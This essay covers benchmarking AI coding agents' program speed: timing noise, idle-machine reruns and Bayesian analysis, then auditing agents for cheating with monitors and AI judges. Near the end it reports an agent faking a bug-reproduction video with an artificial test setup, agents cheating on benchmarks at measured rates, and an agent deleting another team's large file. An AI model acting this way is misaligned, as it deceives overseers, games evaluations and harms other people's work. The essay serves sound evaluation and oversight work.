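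The order in which the compiler's tools join the pieces of a program can have a similar effect, because it changes where the code sits in memory. With 33 different orders, perlbench's speedup ranged from 0.92 to 1.10. These are extreme cases from old processors. Across all the programs tested, the median range was 1% to 2% on one machine and 4% to 8% on an older one. Rebuilding the same source code may also change performance. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* describes ten supposedly identical builds of a Java virtual machine that performed differently on the same benchmark.

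The lbm and perlbench measurements came from machines doing very little other work, and repeated timings agreed closely. An idle machine therefore wouldn't have removed the bias, and more repetitions on one setup would only have made the wrong answer look more precise. Mytkowicz and colleagues propose varying the setup. They combined 22 environment sizes with 22 joining orders, giving 484 setups, and estimated perlbench's speedup at 1.007, plus or minus 0.003. This method works only for the sources of bias that the tester thinks to vary.

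Biases of this kind can make a program look faster or slower, but they are usually too small to explain a time several times longer than expected. They matter more when the runtimes being compared are close. Chen and colleagues found that most of the reference patches in SWE-Perf, another optimisation benchmark, changed the runtime so little that small timing shifts could hide the improvement.

### How noise makes a program look fast

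Suppose the original program takes 1.0 second, but the harness records 1.5 because of interference. If the agent submits the program unchanged and the harness times it correctly, the measured speedup is 1.5 / 1.0 = 1.5×.

If the same delay affects the submitted copy instead, the speedup is 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67×. When the two errors are equally likely, the arithmetic mean of the speedups is about 1.08×, so a benchmark could report an average improvement of 8% for programs that no one had changed.

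Shypula, Madaan and colleagues saw this kind of error on real hardware in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023). They timed 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a tool designed for precise benchmarking. The mean speedup was 1.12×, and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91×. They switched to a simulated processor, which gives the same time whenever it runs the same program on the same input. Simulation removes random interference but not necessarily fixed bias. Mytkowicz and colleagues found that one program's speedup on a different simulator ranged from 0.8 to 1.1, depending on the order in which its pieces were joined.

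A scoring formula can also turn noise into a positive score. The unmodified programs that Liu and colleagues submitted to Accelerate Bench scored 0.40% on average, not zero, because the formula rewarded apparent speedups but didn't penalize apparent slowdowns. Alternating timed runs of the original and new programs helps keep such errors small. This works well against gradual changes such as heating, which affect both programs about equally, but a brief interruption may still affect only one.

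Noise can also matter more as a program gets faster. A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1% to a 10-second runtime but 20% to a half-second one, so an agent's 20× speedup would measure as about 17×. In one Accelerate Bench task, Liu and colleagues found that the optimised program's runtimes had a typical coefficient of variation of 34%, compared with 3.5% for the original. Anyone who tested the harness only with the original program would have greatly underestimated the noise in the agent's result.

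### When the machine affects what the agent produces

Noise during the agent's run can also change which program it submits, because agents often test several versions and keep the fastest. When Freischuetz and colleagues added artificial errors of about 5% to an automatic tuner's measurements, the tuner needed 100 attempts to reach the performance it had reached in 40 without them. A coding agent doesn't search in the same way, but it could easily discard a useful change after one slow test.

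Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows that resource limits can determine whether an agent succeeds at all. When Anthropic ran the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, up to 6% failed because of infrastructure errors. Its system guaranteed each container the recommended resources but killed any container that exceeded them, so a brief rise in memory use could end a run. To measure the effect, Anthropic tested the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

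Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict limit. Up to three times the recommended resources, the change in score was within the range of chance, largely because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4.

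Fewer crashes can therefore explain only part of the improvement. The extra resources also let the agent use methods it otherwise couldn't, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In one task that required fitting a statistical model, some AI models first installed the standard Python data-science packages. Under tight limits, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other AI models wrote the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needed much less memory.

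The effect was smaller on SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks, as one would expect, since they need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their resource settings.

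Anthropic measured whether agents solved tasks, not how fast their programs ran, but the same limits could affect a runtime benchmark. An agent with little memory might crash before submitting anything, or choose a slower algorithm because the faster one doesn't fit. Timing the finished program again on a better machine would not show what the agent could have written with more memory.

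## Rerunning the slowest results on an idle machine

Timing a finished program again can show whether the program itself was slow or the machine slowed it down. Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes a comparison of agents in which this distinction mattered. Luu was testing "caveman mode", an add-on that makes a coding agent write as tersely as possible to save money. In one of three small benchmarks, agents had to speed up code in WebAssembly, a format for running fast programs in web browsers.

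One run with caveman mode gave a speedup of 1.027×, and one without it gave 0.987×. After two runs each, both averaged 1.0×. After 50 runs each, the averages were 1.03× with caveman mode and 1.01× without. The standard deviation of single runs was 0.075, much larger than this 0.02 difference, so a few bad timings could have changed the result. If a busy machine had made one of the 50 programs in a group look half as fast as it was, its group's average would have fallen by about 0.01, half the difference.

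Luu checked outlying results and found that the agents hadn't cheated and that the slowest results "did reproduce on a quiet box". This supports Luu's view that agents' work really varies a lot from run to run, at least at the slow end. But Luu presents these as basic checks on benchmarks that each took about 15 seconds to request from an agent, and doesn't say how many results were checked, how slow they were, or how quiet the machine was. Anyone who wants a rerun to persuade others needs to settle these details in advance and publish them.

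### What makes a machine idle

Defining "idle" by four measurements, taken both before and during the session, is safer than relying on a list of running programs. On a cloud server, that list leaves out other customers' jobs, so it isn't enough to confirm that the machine is running only the benchmark.

The Linux load average, which is roughly the number of tasks running or waiting to run over the last few minutes, should be close to zero before the session starts. Linux's "steal" figure, which measures processor time taken by other tenants, should stay at zero throughout.

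The processor's clock speed should also stay constant. *How to benchmark* (Scherer, 2026), a guide for programming-language researchers, recommends fixing it at a fairly low value, typically 2 gigahertz, to prevent slowdowns from heat, and suggests turning off any "turbo" or "boost" mode. Programs then take longer, but they all run under the same conditions.

Finally, a known test program should take its usual time. This can reveal interference that the other measurements miss, such as a neighbour filling the shared cache, which wouldn't show in the load and steal figures. The test program should therefore use plenty of memory as well as doing calculations. The tester also needs earlier timings from the same machine to know the program's usual time and how much it varies.

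A machine dedicated to one customer or team may still fail these tests, because its users may be running backups, compiling software or timing several agents' programs at once. A larger machine may fail them too. Extra cores make a program less likely to have to wait for one, but they also leave room for more jobs that compete for memory. They can also change how the program runs, as they did with the Palabos program, which started a thread for every processor it detected.

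An isolated core is one the tester has reserved for the program while other work continues elsewhere on the machine. McKenney (2017), in *Is Parallel Programming Hard*, explains how to do this on Linux. The tester moves other tasks to the remaining cores, along with interrupts, the signals that devices such as disks and network cards send to make a core stop and respond. McKenney considers moving the tasks sufficient in many cases. But some of the operating system's housekeeping threads are tied to particular cores, and the isolated core still shares memory with the others. In a virtual machine, the tester would also have to isolate the core on the physical host, which often only authorised staff can do.

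### The procedure

The tester should decide what counts as "slowest" before looking at the results, and apply the same rule to every agent. One possible rule is to rerun any program that took more than twice the median time for its task. In the invented comparison of agents A and B, the median of all 40 times is 1.2 seconds, so the limit is 2.4 seconds. Under this rule, the tester would rerun A's programs that took 6, 7 and 9 seconds and none of B's.

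Someone who chose results by eye could easily keep rerunning the programs of the agent they hoped would win. Scherer warns of a similar bias and recommends writing down the expected results beforehand, because people easily believe afterwards that they had expected a surprising result.

The rerun should use the same executable file, not a rebuilt copy, so the harness has to keep that file. The input, random seed, number of threads, memory limit, CPU quota and processor type should also stay the same. Although the quota could have caused the delay, it is better to keep it for the first rerun and lift it in a later one. If the tester removes the quota and moves to an idle machine at the same time, a faster result could come from either change.

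The tester then adds ordinary programs as controls, to learn how fast they run under the new conditions. Five from A and five from B would be reasonable. They have to run in the same session as the slow programs. Scherer advises against comparing timings from different sessions, and gives the example of a laptop that someone forgot to plug in the day before.

The tester usually runs each program once before the timed repetitions, without counting that run, to load its files into the disk cache. If the harness originally timed programs with an empty cache, the tester should clear the cache before each timing instead. Warming up doesn't guarantee steady times. In two of the four benchmarks that Chen and Revels plotted, the average time drifted upwards over successive trials, so it helps to keep every timing in the order it was taken.

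The tester next runs every program once per round for perhaps ten rounds, in a new random order each time. Like alternating two programs, this spreads gradual changes over all of them. The number of rounds matters most for a program that is slow only occasionally. If it is slow one time in five, three runs have a 51% chance of missing the problem (0.8³), and ten runs have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). In the example, ten rounds of the three slow programs and ten controls would take less than four minutes, not counting warm-up.

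For each repetition, the tester records wall-clock time, CPU time and the number of context switches. A context switch happens when a core stops running one thread and starts another. Linux separately counts voluntary switches, when the program has to wait for something, and involuntary ones, when the system gives the core to another task. McKenney provides short code that reads both counts before and after a test and rejects the timing if either has changed. This rule works well for very short measurements, but a program that runs for several seconds will probably have some switches even on an idle machine, so it makes more sense to compare its count with those of the controls. The number of executed instructions is also useful, if the machine can count them. *Accurate and efficient software microbenchmarks* (Lemire, 2023) lists it with elapsed time as something to record.

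A decision rule, also fixed in advance, turns these timings into an outcome. One way is to calculate how much of the original slowness remains:

remaining share = (q / c − 1) / (r / m − 1)

Here r is the program's originally recorded time, and m is the median recorded time of the same agent's controls. On the idle machine, q is the program's median time and c is the controls' median time. Dividing by the controls' times accounts for any small overall difference in speed between the idle machine and the original server.

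The tester might count the slowness as gone if less than 10% of it remains, as repeated if more than 90% remains, and as partly remaining otherwise. Intermittent slowness needs a separate rule because the median can hide it. For example, the tester could classify a program as intermittently slow if its slowest repetition took more than twice as long as its fastest. These limits are arbitrary, but setting them beforehand keeps the tester from adjusting them to suit one agent.

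In the invented comparison, A's controls again take 1.0 second and B's again take 1.2. Each of the slow programs gives steady times over the ten rounds, with these medians:

| Recorded time | Median on the idle machine | Remaining share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 1.0 s | 0% | Slowness vanished |
| 7 s | 1.1 s | 2% | Slowness vanished |
| 9 s | 8.8 s | 98% | Slowness repeated |

### Four outcomes and what to examine next

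When the slowness repeats, as it does for the 8.8-second program, the next step is to profile the program, which means measuring how much time it spends in each of its parts. McKenney describes an old but effective method, which is to interrupt the program at intervals and note what it is doing each time. Tools such as Linux's *perf* automate this.

Sometimes a setting causes the slowness. Scherer points out that in some languages a "debug" build, meant for finding errors, runs several times slower than a "release" build of the same code. This is also a good stage to lift any CPU quota and check how many threads the program starts.

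If the settings are correct, the program may scale badly with its input. To check, the tester can halve the input and time the program again. If the time falls from 8.8 seconds to about 2.2, the running time grows with the square of the input size. McKenney calls a related method differential profiling. The tester profiles the program under two conditions, such as two processors and four, divides each part's time in one profile by its time in the other, and sorts the ratios so that the parts that scale worst come first.

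The arrangement of the input may matter more than its size. Scherer's guide includes a sorting program that splits a list around its first element, sorts the two parts the same way, and joins them. On a random list of 10,000 numbers, the program needs about 150,000 comparisons on average. If the list is already in order, every split leaves one part empty, so the program needs about 50 million. A tester who suspects this kind of problem should try sorted, reversed and repeated values as well as larger inputs.

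A profile only suggests an explanation, which still has to be tested. Scherer advises checking whether the suspected part accounts for most of the difference. A's slow program takes 7.8 seconds longer than its ordinary ones, so a function that takes an extra 3 seconds can't be the whole cause. The tester can also put the slow function into a fast program and see whether that program becomes similarly slow.

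When a program is no longer slow on the idle machine, as happened with the ones recorded at 6 and 7 seconds, the next step is to check the original server's logs. They may show which other jobs were running at the time and whether other programs timed in the same few minutes were also slow. Any that were slow should be rerun too, even if their times were under the limit. If the harness recorded only about 1 second of CPU time for the 6-second result, the program spent most of those 6 seconds waiting.

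The tester should also look for accidental differences between the two set-ups, such as a missing memory limit or a disk cache that was empty the first time. If one of these differences or a particular neighbouring job looks like the cause, the tester can recreate it on the idle machine, which should make the program slow again.

Suppose instead that a program recorded at 9 seconds takes 5 on the idle machine, so half of the slowness remains. The program may both have a flaw and have been slowed by interference. It may also be unusually sensitive to other activity on the machine, for example because it keeps a large table in memory. To check for this sensitivity, the tester can run the program and a control next to the same competing job and compare how much each slows down. If the program's time rises from 5 seconds to 9 while the control's barely changes, the program is sensitive to that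 kind of competition. The tester can then profile it to explain the 5 seconds it takes on the idle machine.

Slowness that comes and goes is the hardest outcome to investigate. Suppose nine repetitions, sorted from fastest to slowest, take 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04, 1.05, 3.0 and 3.1 seconds. McKenney gives a statistical method for removing timings spoiled by interference. The tester accepts the fastest third as good, uses the spacing between them to judge the rest, and discards everything after a sudden jump. Here the tester would keep the first seven timings and discard the last two. That would be reasonable if only interference could cause a slow timing, but the rerun is meant to find out whether interference was the cause. Without the slow timings, the program would seem to have no problem. McKenney treats the method as a last resort for when the tester can neither prevent interference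 nor detect it directly.

Plotting the timings in the order they were taken is more informative. If several programs slow down at the same moment, the machine is the likely cause, perhaps because of a task that starts every few minutes. If only one program slows down, it may be making a random choice, and the tester can check whether the slow timings occur with particular random seeds or with higher instruction counts. Some causes are outside the computer. McKenney recalls air conditioners that drew so much power when they started that the computer's voltage briefly fell too low, which sometimes made the computer fail.

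An AI agent can do much of this work, but someone should check the raw timings. In 2025, Luu asked the coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug and prove its answer with a video. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but when Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, Luu found that the agent had built an artificial test environment to produce the effect. Luu also estimates that about half of agents' explanations of when a bug was introduced were completely wrong, and found that most of the wrong ones disappeared when the agents had to confirm them by running code. It seems sensible to require the same check for explanations of why a program is slow.

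### How the Benchmarks Game times programs

The Benchmarks Game is a website that compares programming languages using small programs contributed by volunteers. Under its published method, every program runs on a quiet machine from the start, so nobody has to choose which results to rerun.

The host machine is cut off from networks and has no other load. Before measuring each program, the project clears the disk cache and the swap space (disk space the operating system uses when memory runs short), so each program starts in similar conditions. The project then uses BenchExec to run the program in a container and measure it.

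If the program gives the expected output within a cutoff, usually 5 or 10 minutes, the project measures it 11 more times and discards the output of those repetitions. The website generally shows the lowest elapsed time of the 12. For CPU time, it shows a 95% confidence interval that excludes the first measurement because of the cleared cache. If the interval is tiny, it shows the mean instead. The project also varies the size of the environment variables to reduce the kind of bias that Mytkowicz and colleagues found.

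The project takes extra measurements of some programs to show whether they were slow throughout or only while warming up. For example, it changed some of the Java programs to repeat their calculation 24 times and print the time before and after each repetition.

Programs that exceed the cutoff are measured only once, including some that took four or five hours, so the slowest results are the least thoroughly checked. This is reasonable on an isolated machine, where there is little interference and measuring a five-hour program 12 times would take 60 hours. It would be riskier for an agent benchmark on a shared server, because long times there are more likely to come from interference. Such a benchmark could save time by rerunning very slow programs two or three times instead of 12.

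### How quiet the machine has to be

Scherer thinks much of the advice on quieting machines is excessive for ordinary work. The guide mocks instructions that call for an offline computer on which nobody has opened a web browser for forty days. Scherer runs benchmarks on a personal computer, sometimes while checking email, and argues that testers are the greater danger because they will make mistakes in the set-up and invent wrong explanations for the results. Running the programs several times and investigating anything odd should reveal the noise that matters.

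A demonstration in the guide supports this view. Scherer timed the sorting program described above on a train, with the laptop unplugged, and got an average of 641 milliseconds. Scherer then timed it again alongside a different sorting method, and the averages were 609 milliseconds for the original program and 467 for the other method. The original program's time changed by about 5% between batches, so the conditions were too noisy to detect a difference of 2%, but the other method was still clearly faster, by a factor of 1.30.

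The machine only needs to be quiet enough to measure the difference under investigation. If the known test program's runtime varies by 5%, the machine is quiet enough to tell a 9-second program from a 1-second one. With enough repetitions, it is probably also quiet enough to compare A's usual 1.0 second with B's 1.2. Strict control matters more when two programs differ by a few per cent, as Scherer accepts.

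Using an idle machine doesn't remove bias that is the same in every run. Scherer and colleagues once traced a measured runtime gap of about 10% between two equally fast versions of a program to the position of the code in memory. They confirmed this by building 16 copies with irrelevant constants added to shift the code.

Quieting the machine also helps little when the agents' results vary much more than the timings. In Luu's WebAssembly benchmark, the standard deviation between runs was 0.075. If timing noise alone had a standard deviation of 0.01, removing all of it would reduce the total only to about 0.074, because independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The money would be better spent on more runs by each agent. This argument applies to small, ordinary noise, and a result six times slower than usual is still worth rerunning.

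The other objection is that real users don't have idle machines. The Benchmarks Game says of its own unloaded host, "Of course, that is not how programs are used!" Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #39*, advice for users of Google's C++ code, describes an optimisation that relies on a small table of constants. The table stays in the processor's cache during a benchmark, but in a real program other data may push it out, and fetching it again can take hundreds of clock cycles.

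How much this objection matters depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Microbenchmarking calls for idealized conditions*, Lemire (2018) distinguishes measuring a whole system, such as how quickly a phone retrieves and displays a web page, from measuring one small operation, such as dividing two numbers, and argues that only the second calls for idealised conditions. Rerunning a slow result is closer to the second, even when the program is large, because it is meant to separate the program's own time from everything else.

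Kennelly (2023), in *Performance Tip of the Week #75*, defends small isolated tests by comparing two oracles. One is 90% accurate and answers in 10 minutes, and the other is 99% accurate and takes a month. A small isolated test is less faithful to real use, but it is much faster. By rerunning a slow result, a tester can learn within minutes whether it needs further investigation, even if the rerun doesn't predict how the program would behave on a user's server.

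The original timing on the shared server isn't a good guide to real use either. Other work that happened to be running slowed A's 6-second and 7-second programs, and B's programs may not have run under a similar load. If the benchmark is supposed to measure performance on busy machines, the tester should deliberately add the same background load for both agents.

The developers of SwissMap, a Google data structure for looking up values, similarly timed each operation both with its data always in the cache and with its data never there. Abseil recommends measuring both extremes because a change to the code may help in one case but not the other. An agent benchmark could likewise report each program's time on an idle machine and its time under a fixed, documented load. A user with a crowded server could then look at the second figure, and a program that is fast only on an idle machine would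 no longer have an advantage.

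## What follows when a slow result repeats, or does not

In the invented comparison, the program that agent A submitted with a recorded time of 9 seconds took 8.8 seconds on the idle machine. The two recorded at 6 and 7 seconds took about 1 second each. It is natural to conclude that the 9-second program is slow and that other work on the server delayed the other two. Written out in full, the argument about the 9-second program looks like this:

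1. On a busy machine, the program's recorded time was far above those of comparable programs.
2. The idle machine does not have the interference that the busy machine had.
3. Everything else that affects the runtime was the same on both machines.
4. The program was slow again on the idle machine.
5. Therefore, the program itself is slow.

If interference had caused the long time, removing it should have made the program fast. The program stayed slow, so something else must be the cause. We can conclude that the cause is the program only if we assume there are no other candidates.

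### Where the argument can fail

The original time may not be the program's running time. A harness can start its clock too early and include compilation, or it can run the wrong file, which Endoh's misplaced link would have caused in a timed benchmark. The server may also have been quiet when the harness recorded the time, in which case there was no interference to eliminate and the program was probably already under suspicion.

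A low load average and a normal time for the known test program are good evidence that nothing else is competing for the idle machine's processor or memory, but weaker evidence that the original cause of the delay is gone. For example, if both machines read their input from the same network drive while another team is copying a large dataset to it, a program that reads a lot of data will have to wait for the drive on both machines, even though the idle one looks quiet. The controls would reveal the problem only if some of them also read a lot from the drive.

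The premise that everything else was the same is the hardest to satisfy. Keeping everything the same can also preserve a mistake, because a tester who copies the original settings copies any errors in them. If the harness built this one program in debug mode, the rerun will use the same debug file, and the program will be slow on any machine. The size of the slowdown helps narrow down the cause. The memory-layout effects that Mytkowicz and colleagues measured usually come to a few per cent, so they could explain a program that takes 1.05 seconds when its controls take 1.00, but not one that takes nine times as long. A debug build or a tight CPU quota could explain the larger slowdown.

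The premise can also fail when the machines differ, because a real flaw may not show up on both. The slow Palabos program had counted every processor on its host. On an idle machine with four processors, it would probably have started four threads and finished in seconds. A tester would have blamed interference for the slow result, and the program would still have been slow on a large server.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only this program, on this input, with these settings. It doesn't show why the program is slow or that A often writes slow programs.

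### How far a repeat should change one's mind

Each premise is only probably true, so it makes sense to give the conclusion a probability too. It can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, from three numbers: the probability before the rerun that the program itself is slow (the prior), the probability that a slow program will be slow again, and the probability that a program slowed only by noise will be slow again.

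Take a prior of 0.3, a 0.95 chance that true slowness repeats, and a 0.05 chance that a noisy result does. After a repeat, the probability that the program is slow is:

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.32 = 0.89

Among 1,000 slow results, for example, 300 come from slow programs, and 285 of those repeat. The other 700 come from noise, and 35 of those repeat. So 285 of the 320 results that repeat come from slow programs. Only 15 of the 680 that don't repeat do, so failing to repeat lowers the probability that the program is slow from 0.3 to about 0.02.

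Suppose the second machine is also busy, and noise has a 0.4 chance of recurring there. The 700 noisy results then produce 280 repeats, almost as many as the 285 real ones, so a repeat raises the probability that the slowness is real only to 0.50. If the slowness vanishes, the probability still falls to 0.03, nearly as low as on the idle machine, because interference doesn't make a slow program look fast. A tester without an idle machine can therefore put a good deal of trust in a slow result that vanishes, but much less in one that repeats.

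The prior matters as well, as the same calculation shows with other starting points:

| Prior | After a repeat on the idle machine | After a repeat on the busy machine | After vanishing on the idle machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

More reruns on the busy machine can make up for its noise if the noise is independent each time, which is unlikely for four reruns in the same hour. With independent noise, starting from 0.3, three repeats in a row give 0.85 and four give 0.93, so one rerun on the idle machine is worth between three and four on the busy one.

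These inputs are invented, but a tester can estimate real ones. If 32% of a benchmark's slow results have repeated on the idle machine in the past, the two repeat rates above imply that about 30% came from slow programs, since (0.32 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.30. The 0.05 is the most doubtful input because a fixed bias shared by both machines would raise it. If one in ten of the slow results not caused by the program comes from a faulty setting that the tester copies to the idle machine, the repeat rate for results not caused by the program rises from 0.05 to 0.145. The probability that the program is slow after a repeat is then 0.74 instead of 0.89.

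A's slow program took 9 seconds on the server and 8.8 on the idle machine. Random interference would seldom cause nearly the same delay twice, so the close match makes interference less likely than the tester would conclude from the 0.05 alone. It isn't evidence against a quota or a debug build, though, since either would cause the same delay each time. The tester would learn more by checking the settings than by timing the program another ten times.

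### Slow results improve on any rerun

Programs picked for their slow results tend to run faster when timed again, even on the same busy server. This is called regression to the mean. A recorded time depends partly on the program and partly on luck. The slowest times tend to include more bad luck, and the next timing will usually have ordinary luck. Programs picked for their fast results tend to run slower the next time for the same reason.

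A simple formula gives the size of the effect. If differences between programs account for a share *r* of the variance in the recorded times, and independent noise accounts for the rest, the best straight-line prediction is:

expected distance from the mean on the rerun = *r* × original distance from the mean

With *r* = 0.5, a program recorded at 2 seconds above the mean should be about 1 second above it when timed again. Extreme results can move even closer to the mean, because timing noise includes rare, long delays, and many of the longest recorded times will contain one.

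When a slow program speeds up on an idle machine, the idleness may not be the cause. The idle rerun is good evidence that A's 6-second and 7-second programs aren't slow, but it isn't evidence that they needed an idle machine to run fast. They might have taken about one second if they had been timed again on the original server.

To separate the two effects, a tester can rerun both the slow results and the controls on a busy machine and on an idle one, which gives four groups of timings. It is best to use one computer and switch a fixed background load on and off, because two computers would also differ in hardware.

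Suppose an ordinary program takes 1 second when nothing disturbs it. The busy server adds 0.1 seconds to every timing and, one time in twenty, a further pause of 4 seconds. The tester picks out the slow results, and one in eight of them comes from a program that really takes 9 seconds. The average times would then be:

| | Original timing | Rerun, busy | Rerun, idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow results | 5.6 s | 2.3 s | 2.0 s |
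| Controls | 1.1 s | 1.3 s | 1.0 s |

The slow results were 3.6 seconds faster in the idle rerun than in the original timing. They were already 3.3 seconds faster when rerun on the busy machine, so idleness accounts for only 0.3 seconds of the improvement. The controls also ran 0.3 seconds faster on the idle machine than on the busy one. Without the busy rerun, the whole improvement could have been mistaken for an effect of idleness.

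The controls became slower when rerun on the busy server, which is regression to the mean in the other direction. The tester had chosen controls with ordinary results, which left out every timing with a 4-second pause, and on the rerun one control in twenty had such a pause. With real data, the tester would also have to check whether the server was busier the second time.

On the idle machine, the programs with slow results still average 2 seconds, 1 second more than the controls. The programs themselves cause the difference, but only one in eight of them is slow. Those take 9 seconds and the rest take 1, so the tester still has to look at each program separately.

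If the slow programs had been unusually sensitive to a constant load, their average would have stayed near 5.6 seconds on the busy machine and dropped only on the idle one, while the controls would have barely changed. In that case, the idle machine would have been essential for finding the cause.

This affects claims about the server, such as "interference caused most of our slow results", and the decision whether an idle machine is worth the money, but not the verdict on a program whose slowness vanishes. In the example, a second timing on the busy server would have cleared 95% of the wrongly suspected programs.

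### What a clean audit rules out

An audit for cheating calls for the same kind of reasoning, since a clean verdict or a flag can also be wrong. Suppose an auditor reads 60 of an agent's runs, chosen at random, and finds no cheating. If the agent cheats in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of drawing 60 honest ones is:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

At *p* = 5%, this chance is 4.6%. A cheating rate much above 5% would therefore very probably have produced at least one case. The upper bound is usually set at the cheating rate that would give a sample only a 5% chance of containing no cases. Here that rate is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives roughly the same bound, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

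The 4.9% bound assumes that the auditor recognises every cheat. If the auditor recognises only 70% of them, 4.9% is the bound on the cheating that would be caught, and the bound on all cheating is 4.9% / 0.7, or 7%.

Small samples rule out much less than people tend to expect. Suppose the auditor reads five of A's sixteen programs recorded at 1.0 second and finds no cheats. If six of the sixteen were cheats, a random choice of five would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. It would be better to read all sixteen, which would take only an afternoon.

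A published count of zero has the same limits. Across 40 puzzles from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, Hamin and Edelman identified three cases of GPT-5 using a solution it had found online, one case of o3 doing so, and none for any other model. If a model attempted each puzzle only once, zero cases would be compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 7%, even if the search missed no cheats.

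The idle machine's controls have the same problem. If the tester times ten controls and none is slow, the chance that the machine slows an ordinary program could still be as high as 0.26. With 0.26 in place of 0.05, a repeated slow result would raise the probability that the program is slow to only 0.61. Controls from many sessions would give a much tighter bound than ten from one session.

### Estimating how many cheats an audit misses

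To get a figure such as 70%, an auditor needs transcripts in which they already know who cheated. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested its automated monitor on cheating examples that people had identified by hand. It still describes its published cheating rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. Testing on these examples probably overstates the monitor's detection rate, since they exclude cheating that people missed and the monitor may miss too.

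In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used one, without relying on anyone's judgement. An auditor could give the resulting transcripts to an AI judge and count how many of the known cheats it misses. The labels would be reliable, but a judge that recognises planted shortcuts may do worse on shortcuts that agents invent.

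The most direct method is to read some of the runs that raised no alarm. Vaid did this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a large study of AI agents working in teams. A fixed program flagged suspicious submissions. Language models then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others, without knowing which experimental group each came from. The models confirmed 78% of the flags in the first experiment and, after Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4% in the next six.

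Reading a random 10% of the unflagged runs makes it possible to estimate how many cheats the detector missed, which reading only the flagged runs cannot do. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 runs and readers confirm 47 as cheats. They also read 95 of the 950 unflagged runs and find two cheats. Since that is a tenth of the unflagged runs, the best estimate is that the detector missed 20 cheats and caught 47 of 67 (70%). This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two cases. The number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 70, which would put the detection rate anywhere from 96% down to 40%.

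### How many flags are right

An accurate AI judge can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose agents cheat in 2% of runs, and the judge catches 98% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, which is close to the best measured performance. Out of 10,000 runs, the judge flags 196 of the 200 that contain cheating and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Only 196 of its 686 flags, or 29%, are correct.

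A repeated slow result and a flag from the judge are about equally strong evidence. A repeat is 19 times as likely from a slow program as from a noisy timing (0.95 / 0.05), and a flag is 19.6 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest run (0.98 / 0.05). The probability is higher after a repeat (0.89) than after a flag because the timing example starts at 30% and the audit at 2%. The timing example starts higher because the tester had already picked out the slow results before the rerun, whereas the judge reads everything.

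For the same reason, a flag on a suspiciously fast program deserves more weight than a flag on an ordinary one. If 30% of the results in an extreme range of speeds were cheats, 89% of the flags there would be correct. Even at the 2% rate, the lack of a flag is informative, because only 4 of the 9,314 unflagged runs contain cheating.

If a second judge with the same accuracy also flagged a run, the probability that the run cheated could rise from 29% to 89%, provided the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. But two judges built on the same model, or following the same instructions, may well misread the same unusual but honest optimisation. It is safer for a person to read the flagged commands, and 686 transcripts are much more manageable than 10,000.

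### The rate has to fit the agent and the task

The 2% is an assumption, and no single figure would suit every agent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, lists how often each model cheated on ordinary agent tasks. In its newest model reports, the highest rate is more than twenty times the lowest. The last column below shows what share of flags would be correct if the same judge, with 98% detection and 5% false alarms, read each model's runs.

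| Model | Runs with cheating | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 82% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rate at the top of the range, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At that rate, 97% of flags would be right. The same flag would therefore probably be a false alarm for Astra and correct for Hydrogen. Using the rates to settle individual cases would be unfair, because an honest Hydrogen run would lose its result for what other Hydrogen runs did. The rates help predict how much checking each agent's flags will need, but someone still has to read the flags.

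An auditor also cannot simply copy a model's rate from Gray Swan to a runtime benchmark, because each rate is a mean over 25 scenarios that may differ widely. Astra's rate of 0.8% could mean that it cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a benchmark resembled that one scenario, 20% would be the better starting point, and 83% of flags would be correct instead of 14%.

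The scenarios also cover behaviour that has little to do with timing. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Knowing how an agent treats other people's files is not enough to tell whether it would tamper with a clock.

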